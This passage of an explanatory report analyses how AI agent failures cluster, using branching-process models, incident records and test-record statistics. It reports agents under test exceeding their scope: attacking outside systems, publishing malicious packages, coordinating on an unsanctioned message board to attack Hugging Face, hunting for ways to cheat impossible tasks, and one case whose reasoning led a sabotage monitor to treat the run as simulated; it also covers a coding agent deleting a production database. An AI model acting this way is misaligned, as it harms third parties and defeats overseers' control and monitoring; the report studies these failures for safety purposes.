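| 0.99 | 100 | 990,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | about 1 in 40 |

Raising m by a tenth, from 0.9 to 0.99, multiplies the mean by ten and the variance by 1,100.

*Self-organized model of cascade spreading* (2010) gives an approximation for the chance that a cluster has exactly k failures:

P(N = k) ≈ m^(k−1) e^(k(1−m)) / (√(2π) k^(3/2)).

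For any fixed m below 1, the first two factors together shrink exponentially, so the tail is eventually light. At m = 0.99, however, the exponential decline becomes strong only at around 20,000 failures, and below that the distribution looks much like a power law. At m = 1, the exponential factors disappear and k^(−3/2) remains. The tail index is then 0.5, so even the mean is infinite, although every cluster eventually stops.

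When m is above 1, some clusters never die out by themselves (about 18% of them at m = 1.1). In a finite system, these clusters stop only after spreading through a large part of it. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes the resulting distribution as having two peaks, one for small clusters and one for clusters near a fixed share of the whole network.

This use of branching processes comes from research on blackouts, in which one overloaded line fails and pushes its load onto others. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) uses the average number of outages that each outage causes to measure how readily a blackout spreads and to predict its total size. *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) argues that the Poisson assumption is reasonable when a failure could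 affect very many components, each with a small probability. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) finds that, in a model of lines sharing load, the distribution of the number of failed lines approaches that of the total size of a branching process as the network grows.

However, not all grid researchers accept that blackouts grow by a branching process, which would produce many small steps. In simulations of a network called SciGRID, *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) found that nearly 98% of blackouts at moderate load, and 90% at high load, involved a single disconnection. A heavy-tailed distribution of total harm therefore doesn't prove that failures spread, because one step may do a great deal of harm.

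*From Spark to Fire* (2026) applies a related infection model to language-model agents. At each step, an agent adopts an error from each agent it listens to with probability β, and drops an error it holds with probability δ. While errors are rare, they spread if β times the largest eigenvalue of the communication network exceeds δ. Suppose, for illustration, that β = 0.05 and δ = 0.3. If ten agents all read one another's messages, the eigenvalue is 9, and one mistaken agent passes its error to 0.45 others per step for an average of 3.3 steps. That makes m about 1.5, so the error spreads. If each agent reads only one other in a ring, the eigenvalue is 1, m is about 0.17, and the error dies out.

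The experiments in *From Spark to Fire* broadly agree, with errors saturating quickly in highly connected groups and in groups that communicate through a hub. The fitted values are less reliable because, in groups that worked in stages, fitting one of the two versions of the model often put β at its upper limit and δ at zero.

More connections can also help, because they give a correct message another route. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that corrupted messages between agents in 29,000 runs. Groups with a flat structure still completed 53% of their tasks, compared with about 3% for chains and hierarchies. This result probably differs from the infection model's because the failures start differently. A corrupted message does little harm if the original survives elsewhere, but an agent that has adopted an error repeats it to every agent it messages.

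An operator can look for spread by checking whether the input to each failure contains the output of an earlier one, its parent. The share of failures that have a parent estimates m. If 200 failures form 20 clusters, 180 of them have a parent and m is about 0.9. The estimate tends to be too low in a short log, because the rare large clusters that would raise it are missing. An operator can also insert errors deliberately. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent responds to an error in its input and combines the responses to predict how far errors travel through the system. Its experiments support using the method to compare how strongly errors spread in different systems, which is easier than determining whether m is 0.9 or 0.99.

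### An early mistake in a long run

A single agent's early mistake can also cause later ones. If it wrongly records a supplier's invoice as valid, it may approve the payment, update the budget and answer the auditor's questions on that basis. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails irreversibly with probability 0.05. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps when r = 0, and about 60% do when r = 0.25.

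If every contaminated step counts as a failure, the same model gives the size of a cluster. Without recovery, a contamination lasts 20 steps on average, with a variance of 380. With r = 0.25, it lasts 3.3 steps on average, with a variance of about 8. In both cases the tail shrinks exponentially as long as r is the same for every mistake. If r varies and is sometimes close to zero, and irreversible failure is also unlikely, the run can stay contaminated for a very long time. This case has the same mathematics as the repeated-fault model, except that the probability of leaving contamination replaces the detection probability q.

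Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs show contamination in practice. The runs come from two public collections, mostly of agents answering questions or writing programs. A language model annotated them, reading each log from beginning to end and filling in a 38-field record. It identified the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, the steps that reused the faulty information, any evidence against it, and any response.

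Faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run in the 88 runs for which the study measured this. The median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was two thirds of the run. In 58 of the 95 runs, the fault entered while an agent was planning or carrying out an action. In 71, the first thing it corrupted was the agent's understanding of the task, such as a plan or a list of facts. Wrong decisions made despite adequate information were the most common origin, at 42%, followed by fabricated facts or results, at 26%.

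People had separately marked the step they considered decisive in each of the same 88 runs. The model's choice of origin was within one step of theirs in 59% of runs. It was earlier than theirs in 37 runs, usually because a plan or fact sheet already contained the assumption on which the decisive step relied. These results give some reassurance about the model's annotation. The researchers also checked by hand the 11 runs in which the model placed the origin later than people did, but nobody has yet checked the records more broadly.

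The study also labels seven ways in which errors develop. A run can have several.

| Dynamic | What happens | Runs out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | An agent keeps and reuses wrong information | 74 |
| Observability debt | The log lacks links needed to find the cause | 44 |
| Repeated exposure | More steps give more chances of an error | 38 |
| Drift | The run departs from its goal, plan or policy | 36 |
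| Cascade | One error influences several later events | 23 |
| Resource exhaustion | The run uses up its budget | 18 |
| External impact | Consequences remain after the agent's state is restored | 0 |

The zero for external impact reflects the sandboxes in which these agents worked and says nothing about agents that can send payments.

Contradicting evidence was often available before the symptom appeared (in 68 runs), but agents acted on it in only seven. When an agent noticed that it was looping, it typically changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

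Errors also seem to make further errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Task difficulty could explain that gap, since hard tasks make both the first and later edits more likely to fail. Experiments that insert wrong outputs into an agent's history avoid this problem, and they also find lower accuracy afterwards.

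Contamination appears in a log as an early statement that no tool result supports but that the agent later treats as settled. It is the likely cause if restarting the task from a blank history removes the problem but retrying from the current state does not.

### Agents that copy one another

Suppose several agents decide, one after another, whether a supplier is legitimate. Each has some evidence of its own and can see what all the earlier agents decided, but not why. A rational agent goes along with its predecessors unless its own evidence outweighs theirs. A wrong consensus can then last until an agent with unusually strong evidence comes along.

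*The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, 2017) analyses this situation when private evidence can be arbitrarily strong. Every agent after some point decides correctly, but the expected time until that point can be infinite, depending on how often strong evidence occurs.

The log-likelihood ratio measures an agent's private evidence as the logarithm of how much it favours one answer over the other. If the private signals are Gaussian, very strong evidence is extremely rare and the expected time is infinite. If the chance of misleading evidence stronger than x falls only as a power of x, in both directions, the expected time is finite. Heavy tails help here because strong evidence breaks up a mistaken consensus.

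With Gaussian signals of mean ±1 and variance 1, the combined evidence in the decisions of t agents is roughly 2.8√(ln t), which is about 6 for 100 agents and 9 for 10,000. If the agents could see one another's evidence as well as their decisions, the combined evidence would be about 200 and 20,000, and the expected time to become correct would be finite for any distribution of signals.

The expected number of wrong decisions is infinite, as is the expected time until the last mistake. The second fact alone does not imply the first, since agents may be right for a long while and then make one late mistake. But the formulas in the paper imply that the chance of agent t being wrong falls more slowly than any negative power of t, so the sum of these chances over all agents is infinite.

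The model assumes rational agents whose evidence is independent given the truth. Agents built on the same language model violate the independence assumption, which should make copying worse. If the strength of each agent's private evidence is limited, even rational agents can get permanently stuck on the wrong answer, because a long enough consensus outweighs anything one agent could learn. Language models weigh evidence less exactly than the theory requires, and they could defer to others more or less than rational agents would. Reid and colleagues call the practical danger "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating the question independently.

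When agents copy each other, they agree for long stretches, and the reasons they give mostly refer to earlier decisions. The operator can test for copying by hiding those decisions from a random sample of agents. If these agents disagree with the consensus much more often than the others do, the consensus contains less independent evidence than it seems to.

### Tipping points

A small change can have a large effect if it pushes a system over a threshold. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that random fluctuations near such a threshold can produce heavy-tailed damage. Let z be a fluctuating quantity, such as the resources available to a system or the intensity of attacks on it. Below a critical value z_c, the system stays in a safe state and causes no damage. Above z_c, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant state,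 causing damage that depends on how far it jumps.

The argument assumes that z has a positive probability density around z_c, that damage always increases with the size of the jump, and that one variable is enough to describe the system. It also makes two assumptions about the size of the jump, which have different consequences.

Perrier's proof first assumes that the jump becomes infinitely large as z approaches z_c from above. If damage is proportional to (z − z_c)^(−k), it exceeds y only when z falls in a band just above z_c whose width is proportional to y^(−1/k). Any ordinary density for z, including a Gaussian, then gives damage a power-law tail with index 1/k, so the variance is infinite if k is at least 1/2.

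The proof then uses the standard formula for a type of tipping point called a fold, in which the jump grows with the square root of z − z_c. Large damage now requires z to go far beyond the threshold. If damage is the square of the jump, it is proportional to z − z_c and has the same kind of tail as z. A Gaussian z gives light-tailed damage and a power-law z gives power-law damage, so crossing the threshold does not create the heavy tail.

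Under either assumption, damage can occur only if z crosses the threshold, so extreme damage is at most as likely as a crossing. Perrier also treats the two probabilities as practically equivalent for very large damage. That does not follow, because the chance of damage above y falls towards zero as y grows, while the chance of crossing stays the same. Perrier offers no data and does not say what z would be in a real AI system.

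In the branching process, for example, the mean cluster size is 1/(1 − m), which grows without limit as m rises to 1. Suppose that m varies between tasks with density 2(1 − m) between 0 and 1, so that its average is 1/3 and it never reaches 1. The mean cluster then has only 2 failures, but the variance is infinite and the tail index is 1.5, as in the uneven system of the previous section. If m were 1/3 for every task, the mean would be 1.5 and the variance about 1.1. The average m is therefore a poor guide to risk if some tasks have m close to 1.

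Clusters that grow much faster than the workload are a warning sign. If 10% more traffic makes the average cluster several times larger, m may be approaching 1 at busy times.

### Which mechanisms make the variance infinite

The variance is generally infinite only if whatever ends a cluster can become arbitrarily weak. For late detection, this means that the chance of somebody noticing can get arbitrarily close to zero. The table gives the corresponding conditions for the other mechanisms, ignoring the upper limit that any real system places on its failures.

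| Mechanism | Finite variance, possibly very large | Infinite variance |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | A fixed number of copies, each failing at most once in the period | Not by itself |
| Spread | m fixed below 1 | m = 1, or m that varies and is close to 1 often enough |
| Contamination | The same positive chance of ending at every step | A chance of ending that is close to zero often enough |
| Copying | Strong private evidence has a power-law tail | Gaussian private signals |
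| Tipping point | Damage grows past the threshold and z has a light tail | Damage rises steeply enough towards the threshold, or z has a heavy enough tail |

Common causes still matter because they multiply the effect of the other mechanisms. If 1,000 copies are expected to produce 10 initial failures a day, and each starts a cluster with m = 0.9, the expected total is 100 failures a day. The standard deviation of that total is about 100 if the copies fail independently and about 330 if their initial failures are correlated with ρ = 0.1.

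## What recorded incidents and tests show so far

The public record of agent failures contains good evidence of overdispersion, some reason to suspect a heavy tail, and almost no information about whether the variance is infinite. About a hundred test runs can be enough to show that failures cluster. Estimating a tail index requires dozens of large clusters, counted the same way, and some idea of how many similar clusters never became public.

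Much of the best evidence comes from cybersecurity tests in 2026. Between 21 July and 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or systems outside the test. Mondaq's legal commentary *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* points out that the causes differed and that none of the incidents arose in ordinary commercial use. The number of incidents therefore can't be used to calculate a failure rate for any product.

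### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, all in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

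If the 19 actions had been independent and equally likely to occur in any run, the expected number of runs affected would be

122 × [1 − (121/122)^19] ≈ 17.7.

The chance of ten or fewer is about 1 in 18 million. The counts of actions per run are also overdispersed. From the totals, their variance-to-mean ratio must be between 1.8, if the ten runs shared the actions as evenly as possible, and 4.7, if one run had as many as the totals allow.

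Differences between models might explain this. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. The last column of the table gives the expected number of affected runs if each model's actions had fallen independently among its own runs.

| Model | Runs | Actions | Runs affected | Expected runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 14.2 |
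| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 19 | 10 | 16.2 |

Adjusting for differences between the models lowers the expected number from 17.7 to 16.2, closing only about a fifth of the gap. In Mythos 5's runs alone, the chance of nine or fewer is still about 1 in 2,800.

AISI's account suggests three sources for the rest of the clustering. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. One agent also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Nineteen actions are too few to separate the effects of persistence, a common cause and spread.

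The same dependence weakens the comparison between models. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If the runs were independent and both models equally prone to it, GPT-5.6 Sol would have at most one of the ten affected runs about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, because an agent could find what an earlier one had left behind.

These figures don't show a heavy tail, because no run can have had more than nine actions, and many light-tailed distributions would fit that. The figure of 10 in 122 is also not a failure rate for commercial agents, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* stresses, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards.

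### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorized access to an organization's systems, each involving a different organization. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval for the expected number is 0.62 to 8.8, which corresponds to a rate between 1 in 228,000 and 1 in 16,000 runs.

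Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the runs as independent. Anthropic later explained that the same outside partner had built all the evaluations involved, and that in each case a misconfiguration had left internet access open although the model's instructions said there was none. One of the three incidents consisted of four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 that all attacked the same target, so six runs were affected in total. If the 141,006 runs came in hypothetical batches of 100 per evaluation, six affected runs scattered at random would put at least four in the same batch about once in 190 million tries.

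If one faulty arrangement with one partner caused all three incidents, the review contains a single independent event. The 95% interval for the expected number of such events is then 0.025 to 5.6. Its upper end is about 220 times its lower end, compared with 14 times for three independent incidents. The interval also doesn't estimate how many runs the next faulty arrangement would affect. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly describes a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than a set of independent model failures.

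The common cause also affected OpenAI's models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that OpenAI models tested by the same partner, Irregular, broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company in the exercise. Using models from different developers gives little protection if they all run in the same faulty environment.

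Anthropic also had to revise its count, because its first scan, which used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, missed some. Staff found them in August while assembling material for outside investigators. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven affected runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, closely reviewed 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as severe.

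Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of 1 in 120 million, about 2,600 times lower than the first estimate. The rate fell because the wider search added a huge number of transcripts from other kinds of work, including training, that offered much less opportunity for this sort of failure, not because the agents had become safer. Operators instead need to know the chance of failure when the environment is faulty.

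Anthropic's later simulations come closer to that. In a replica of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how well these results carry over to real systems. If they do, the incidents were rare mainly because the faulty environment was rare. Ten independent runs of a newer model in such an environment would produce three harmful runs on average, with about a 97% chance of at least one.

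Counting affected runs also leaves out how much happened in each one. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In another, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 systems. Each of these two runs would count as one failure, although counting individual actions might put the second in the thousands.

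The review also provides a little evidence that detection probability varies between faults. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or reckless behaviour. They would have caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. In that case, the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A handful of incidents can't establish a distribution for q, but in the repeated-fault model, large clusters arise in this way, when the most damaging fault is also the hardest to detect.

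### Seven hundred agents in one attack

The largest cluster of recorded incidents comes from the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and they were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these then took part in the attack, which began on 11 July and wound down over the next two days.

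According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, and its staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

Suppose there were 20,000 agents and each independently had a 3.5% chance of joining. The average would be 700 and the standard deviation only 26, so almost every repetition would produce between 600 and 800 attackers. It is hard to believe that the real range was so narrow, since there might have been no joint attack at all if no agent had set up a message board. One episode isn't enough to estimate a variance, but the investigators could read the messages agents used to recruit and direct one another.

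The attempts to cheat also had a common cause. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The spread factor m can't be estimated from this cluster alone. If every one of the 700 agents after the first joined because of another agent, the share with a parent would be 699/700, or 0.999, but any cluster of 700 with a single origin gives that figure, whatever the true m. Investigators also studied this cluster because it was large, so a fair estimate would have to include the times an agent left a message and got no answer.

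The number 700 also doesn't show how large the attack could have become. METR could not establish why so many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. Kahn (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that the investigators thought OpenAI had probably shut down those evaluations without realizing what the agents were doing. Statisticians call an observation censored when something unrelated to its natural end cuts it short, as a shutdown like this would. Kahn also notes that OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the activity logs.

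Agents attacked OpenAI's own networks from 13 to 19 July, but the underlying fault lasted longer. One agent sent the first known message to others on 12 May, 68 days before the alert. An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know about the board or its importance. The detection probability q is the chance of both noticing a failure and stopping the fault behind it, so it can be low even when people have already seen the failures.

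### Failures in ordinary use

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* attributes both deletions to a single command. The failure count N was therefore 1, so the danger lay entirely in the severity of that failure, and checking between failures would not have helped.

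The severity of even this simple event is hard to determine. The summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), from a less established site, also gives 30 hours, but reports that the hosting company's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of getting involved and that full reconstruction would take weeks. Anyone fitting a distribution to such losses would have to decide how large this one was.

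Other failures in deployed products repeated many times before anybody stopped them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose faulty access check reached more than 170 apps before anybody noticed, and an assistant that kept returning content from over 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. In a much smaller case, an agent asked to find cheap eggs bought a dozen for about $31. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate kinds of failure, so the cases are not evidence of how often such failures happen.

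### What the incident databases can't count

Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public repositories, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. The repositories together held 3,754 records on 17 June 2026, so the collection does not include the July incidents. The researchers searched for agent products, an "agentic" tag and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, then checked 950 candidates against press reports. To see what the search had missed, they examined a random sample of 280 of the remaining records and found 23 that belonged in the collection. That rate implies that the search missed about 230 incidents in the two repositories.

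The study sorted the 695 incidents into 12 types of failure, such as an agent exceeding its instructions (261 incidents) or users lacking control over it (81). It also recorded whether the user took part in each step or the agent led the work. Two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents and agreed closely. All 12 types occurred in both closely supervised and more autonomous use, which is good evidence that each type can happen in either setting.

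The researchers say that their counts describe the reported record, not how common incidents are in deployment. The agent led the work in 242 incidents, or 35%. If such agents did 10% of all the work, their incident rate would be nearly five times that of more closely supervised agents. If they did half of the work, their rate would be about half as high as that of the supervised agents. Nobody has recorded how much of the work each group did, so the 35% is compatible with either conclusion. The study also counts each incident once, whether it involved a box of eggs or 20,000 repositories, so its counts don't show how cluster sizes are distributed.

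The overlap between the repositories gives a rough idea of how many incidents both miss. Of 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AI Incident Database incidents with "agent" in the title, six appeared in both. If the repositories had picked up incidents independently, there would be about 20 × 16 / 6, or 53, such incidents in total, and about 23 would be in neither. The true total is probably higher, because both repositories rely on press coverage, so an incident in one is more likely than average to be in the other.

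The way repositories group incidents can also hide clusters. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers all 19 actions that AISI found. If a later case has the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident, the editors file it as a "variant" of the first. This is sensible for a catalogue of what can go wrong, but a fault that occurs a thousand times may appear as a single entry.

Companies also choose what to disclose. Irregular published an account of its testing incidents in August 2026, but The Blaze complains that the account gave no total, and quotes a computer scientist who accused the company of making several compromises sound like one. Anthropic was much more specific and so has more recorded incidents, but that is weak evidence that its models are worse.

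Reporting bias can change the apparent tail index. If cluster sizes follow a power law with index α, and the chance of a cluster becoming public grows in proportion to its size raised to the power β, then reported clusters have an index of α − β, up to the size at which every cluster becomes public. With α = 2.5 and β = 1, the true variance is finite, but the reported clusters appear to have an index of 1.5 and infinite variance. Reporting bias can also make the tail look thinner than it is, because the faults with the lowest q may never become known.

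Records of small failures and near misses would help correct for this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations have formal systems for collecting them. According to Eurasia Review, three US agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 that define a "control incident" for highly capable agents, but there is still no common international record of failures and near misses.

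### Borrowing a tail index

Even with a clean list of large clusters, the usual estimate of α from the k largest would have a standard error of about α/√k. With ten clusters and an estimate of 1.5, the 95% interval would run from about 0.6 to 2.4, which includes an infinite mean at the low end and a finite variance at the high end. Ruling out a finite variance would take about 35 clusters, even if the estimate stayed at 1.5 and the power law held exactly. There are fewer public incidents than that, and they are reported in incompatible units, such as agents, runs, actions, apps and repositories.

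Cyber losses are an obvious substitute, and the tail indices that Chen and Wang collected for them run from 0.6 to 0.7. At an index of 0.65, more than one in five losses above any given level exceeds ten times that level, compared with about one in 32 at an index of 1.5. If agents' failures were distributed like cyber losses, no average taken from a test would be very useful.

However, there are good reasons not to apply the number to AI agents. Part of the spread in cyber losses may come from differences in the victims' size rather than in how many things went wrong. Most of these losses involve human attackers, who choose rich targets and may stop once they have what they want. An agent's operator can also limit in advance how many actions the agent takes. And cyber losses have their own reporting biases, which could make their tail look heavier than it is.

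### Incoherent errors

A rather different kind of evidence comes from asking a model the same question many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, ask whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being a "hot mess" whose errors follow no pattern. They split the average error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

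and define incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, and one whose errors are entirely random has an incoherence of 1.

Researchers tested reasoning models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, which the researchers call their most robust finding. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks but not on hard ones. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of a wrong goal.

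One objection to measuring incoherence as variance's share of the total error is that it can rise while a model improves in every respect. If bias² falls from 0.16 to 0.01 and variance falls from 0.04 to 0.03, the total error drops by four fifths, but incoherence rises from 20% to 75%. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and say they care about the composition of the error, not its rate. They also acknowledge that the method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can show about open-ended goals.

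It is also easy to read too much reassurance into incoherent errors. One might expect that if errors are mostly random, copies of an agent will seldom fail together. Suppose each answer is simply right or wrong, and the model fails on a given question with probability p. Then bias² is p², the variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to p. Averaging over questions gives

incoherence = (1 − p̄)(1 − ρ),

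where p̄ is the average failure rate and ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same question. The 1,000 copies of the previous section, with a failure rate of 1% and ρ = 0.1, would have an incoherence of 89%. They would look like an almost complete hot mess, and yet the standard deviation of their daily failures is about ten times what independent copies would give.

Incoherence and correlation can rise together. Mustahsan and colleagues found that GPT-5 was both more accurate and more correlated than GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, and the formula implies that it was also more incoherent, at about 16% compared with about 5% for GPT-4o. An operator worried about clusters should therefore measure ρ directly.

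Neither number measures the size of the harm. If an agent's mistakes are all different and independent, and each costs a dollar, its errors are highly incoherent but its total loss is light-tailed. An agent that misreads the same policy clause the same way every time has no variance between runs, but it may issue thousands of wrong refunds before anybody notices. High variance between repeated answers therefore does not imply high variance in the size of clusters, or vice versa.

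The Hugging Face attack offers some evidence for both sides of this debate. METR describes hundreds of agents with different tasks cooperating for days on shared projects, which does not look like random error. But OpenAI reports that agents interfered with one another's work and that the effort did not improve their scores. One attack is also weak evidence about typical errors, because a failure in which agents persist is more likely to grow large enough for someone to investigate.

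## What a clean test record can prove

A developer who wants to run an agent unsupervised will often point to a clean test record, such as 30,000 runs without a failure. If the runs were independent and the testers would have noticed any failure, this record puts a fairly tight limit on the failure rate but almost no limit on the size of the clusters of failures that the agent could cause.

### The rule of three

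Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent runs without a failure, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For 30,000 runs, the bound is 1 in 10,000.

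The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate may be far lower. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The probability that the true rate is below the bound isn't always 95%, because it also depends on what the tester believed before the test. It is 95% if the tester considered all rates equally likely, and lower if there were good reasons to expect failures.

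The rule covers only failures that testers would have noticed. For any report of "zero events", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for events, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If testers notice only one failure in ten, the bound on the failure rate after 30,000 clean runs rises to 1 in 1,000.

### What 30,000 similar runs are worth

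Test runs usually come in groups that share a task, an environment or a prompt. Suppose the 30,000 runs consist of 300 groups of 100, and failures within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the number of failures is then 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 times what independent runs would give, by the variance formula for copies with a common cause. The 30,000 runs are equivalent to 30,000/50.5, or about 594, independent runs, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000.

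An agent this bad can still pass. Suppose 1% of groups contain some condition, such as a misconfigured tool, that makes the agent fail half the time, and that the agent never fails otherwise. The correlation is then about 0.5 and the failure rate is 1 in 200. The agent passes if none of the 300 groups contains the condition, and the chance of that is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

A bound of 1 in 200 is close to the worst case for a correlation of 0.5. If failure probabilities vary between groups according to a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is about 1 in 520. If all the runs in half of the groups share a single draw and the other runs are independent, the bound is about 1 in 5,000. A tester who knows only the correlation should use 1 in 200.

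The tester can't calculate the correlation from a record with no failures, so they have to use an estimate from elsewhere. Mustahsan and colleagues found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 between runs on the same GAIA question. With groups of 100, correlations in that range would put the bound between about 1 in 330 and 1 in 130.

Repeating the same tests more often adds little evidence. At a correlation of 0.5, 300 groups can never provide more evidence than 600 independent runs, however many runs each group contains. Ten runs per group, or 3,000 in all, are already equivalent to 545 independent runs. The developer would have learned much more by using the other 27,000 runs on new tasks and environments.

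### Why a low rate does not limit the clusters

Even an exact failure rate doesn't show whether failures occur singly or in large clusters. An agent that does a million tasks a year and fails at 1 in 10,000 of them averages 100 failures a year. That average could come from about 100 isolated failures every year or from one cluster of 10,000 failures per century.

A test that does find failures may not help much either. Suppose it meets 100 faults from the uneven system, in which detection probability varies between faults and each fault causes 3 failures on average. The chance of seeing a cluster of more than 1,000 failures is about

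100 × 1.33 × 1,000^(−1.5) ≈ 0.4%.

The largest cluster in such a test typically has about 30 failures. In a year of operation with 100,000 faults, the same system produces about four clusters of more than 1,000 failures. The test would have to include about 71,000 faults to have a 95% chance of producing at least one cluster that large.

The rule of three also applies to faults. If none of the 100 faults caused more than 1,000 failures, the upper bound on the share of faults that do is about 3%. At 100,000 faults a year, that would allow up to about 3,000 faults of this size.

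A test's design can also hide large clusters of failures. If every run stops after 50 actions and the next starts fresh, no fault can cause more than 50 failures in a run, even one that would continue for weeks in deployment.

### Testing and fixing

Developers normally fix the faults that a test reveals. Whether a long test can remove nearly all faults depends on how many kinds there are. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk by an engineer who specializes in self-driving cars, compares two vehicles that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. One faces 100 kinds of surprise and the other 100,000. Each drives a billion test miles, and its developer fixes every kind of surprise that occurs.

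| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per occurrence of each kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Expected occurrences of each kind in the test, before fixes | 10 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the test misses a given kind | about 1 in 22,000 | 99% |
| Kinds left after the fixes | almost certainly none | about 99,000 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | no surprises left | 1.01 million |

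The billion miles reduce the rate of surprises by only 1% for the vehicle with 100,000 kinds of surprise, and halving that rate would take about 69 billion miles. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that driving, failing and fixing may never make vehicles acceptably safe, and that they need a way to recognize unfamiliar situations.

Any of the 99,000 remaining kinds could involve a fault that repeats in deployment until somebody notices it, although variety alone does not make clusters large.

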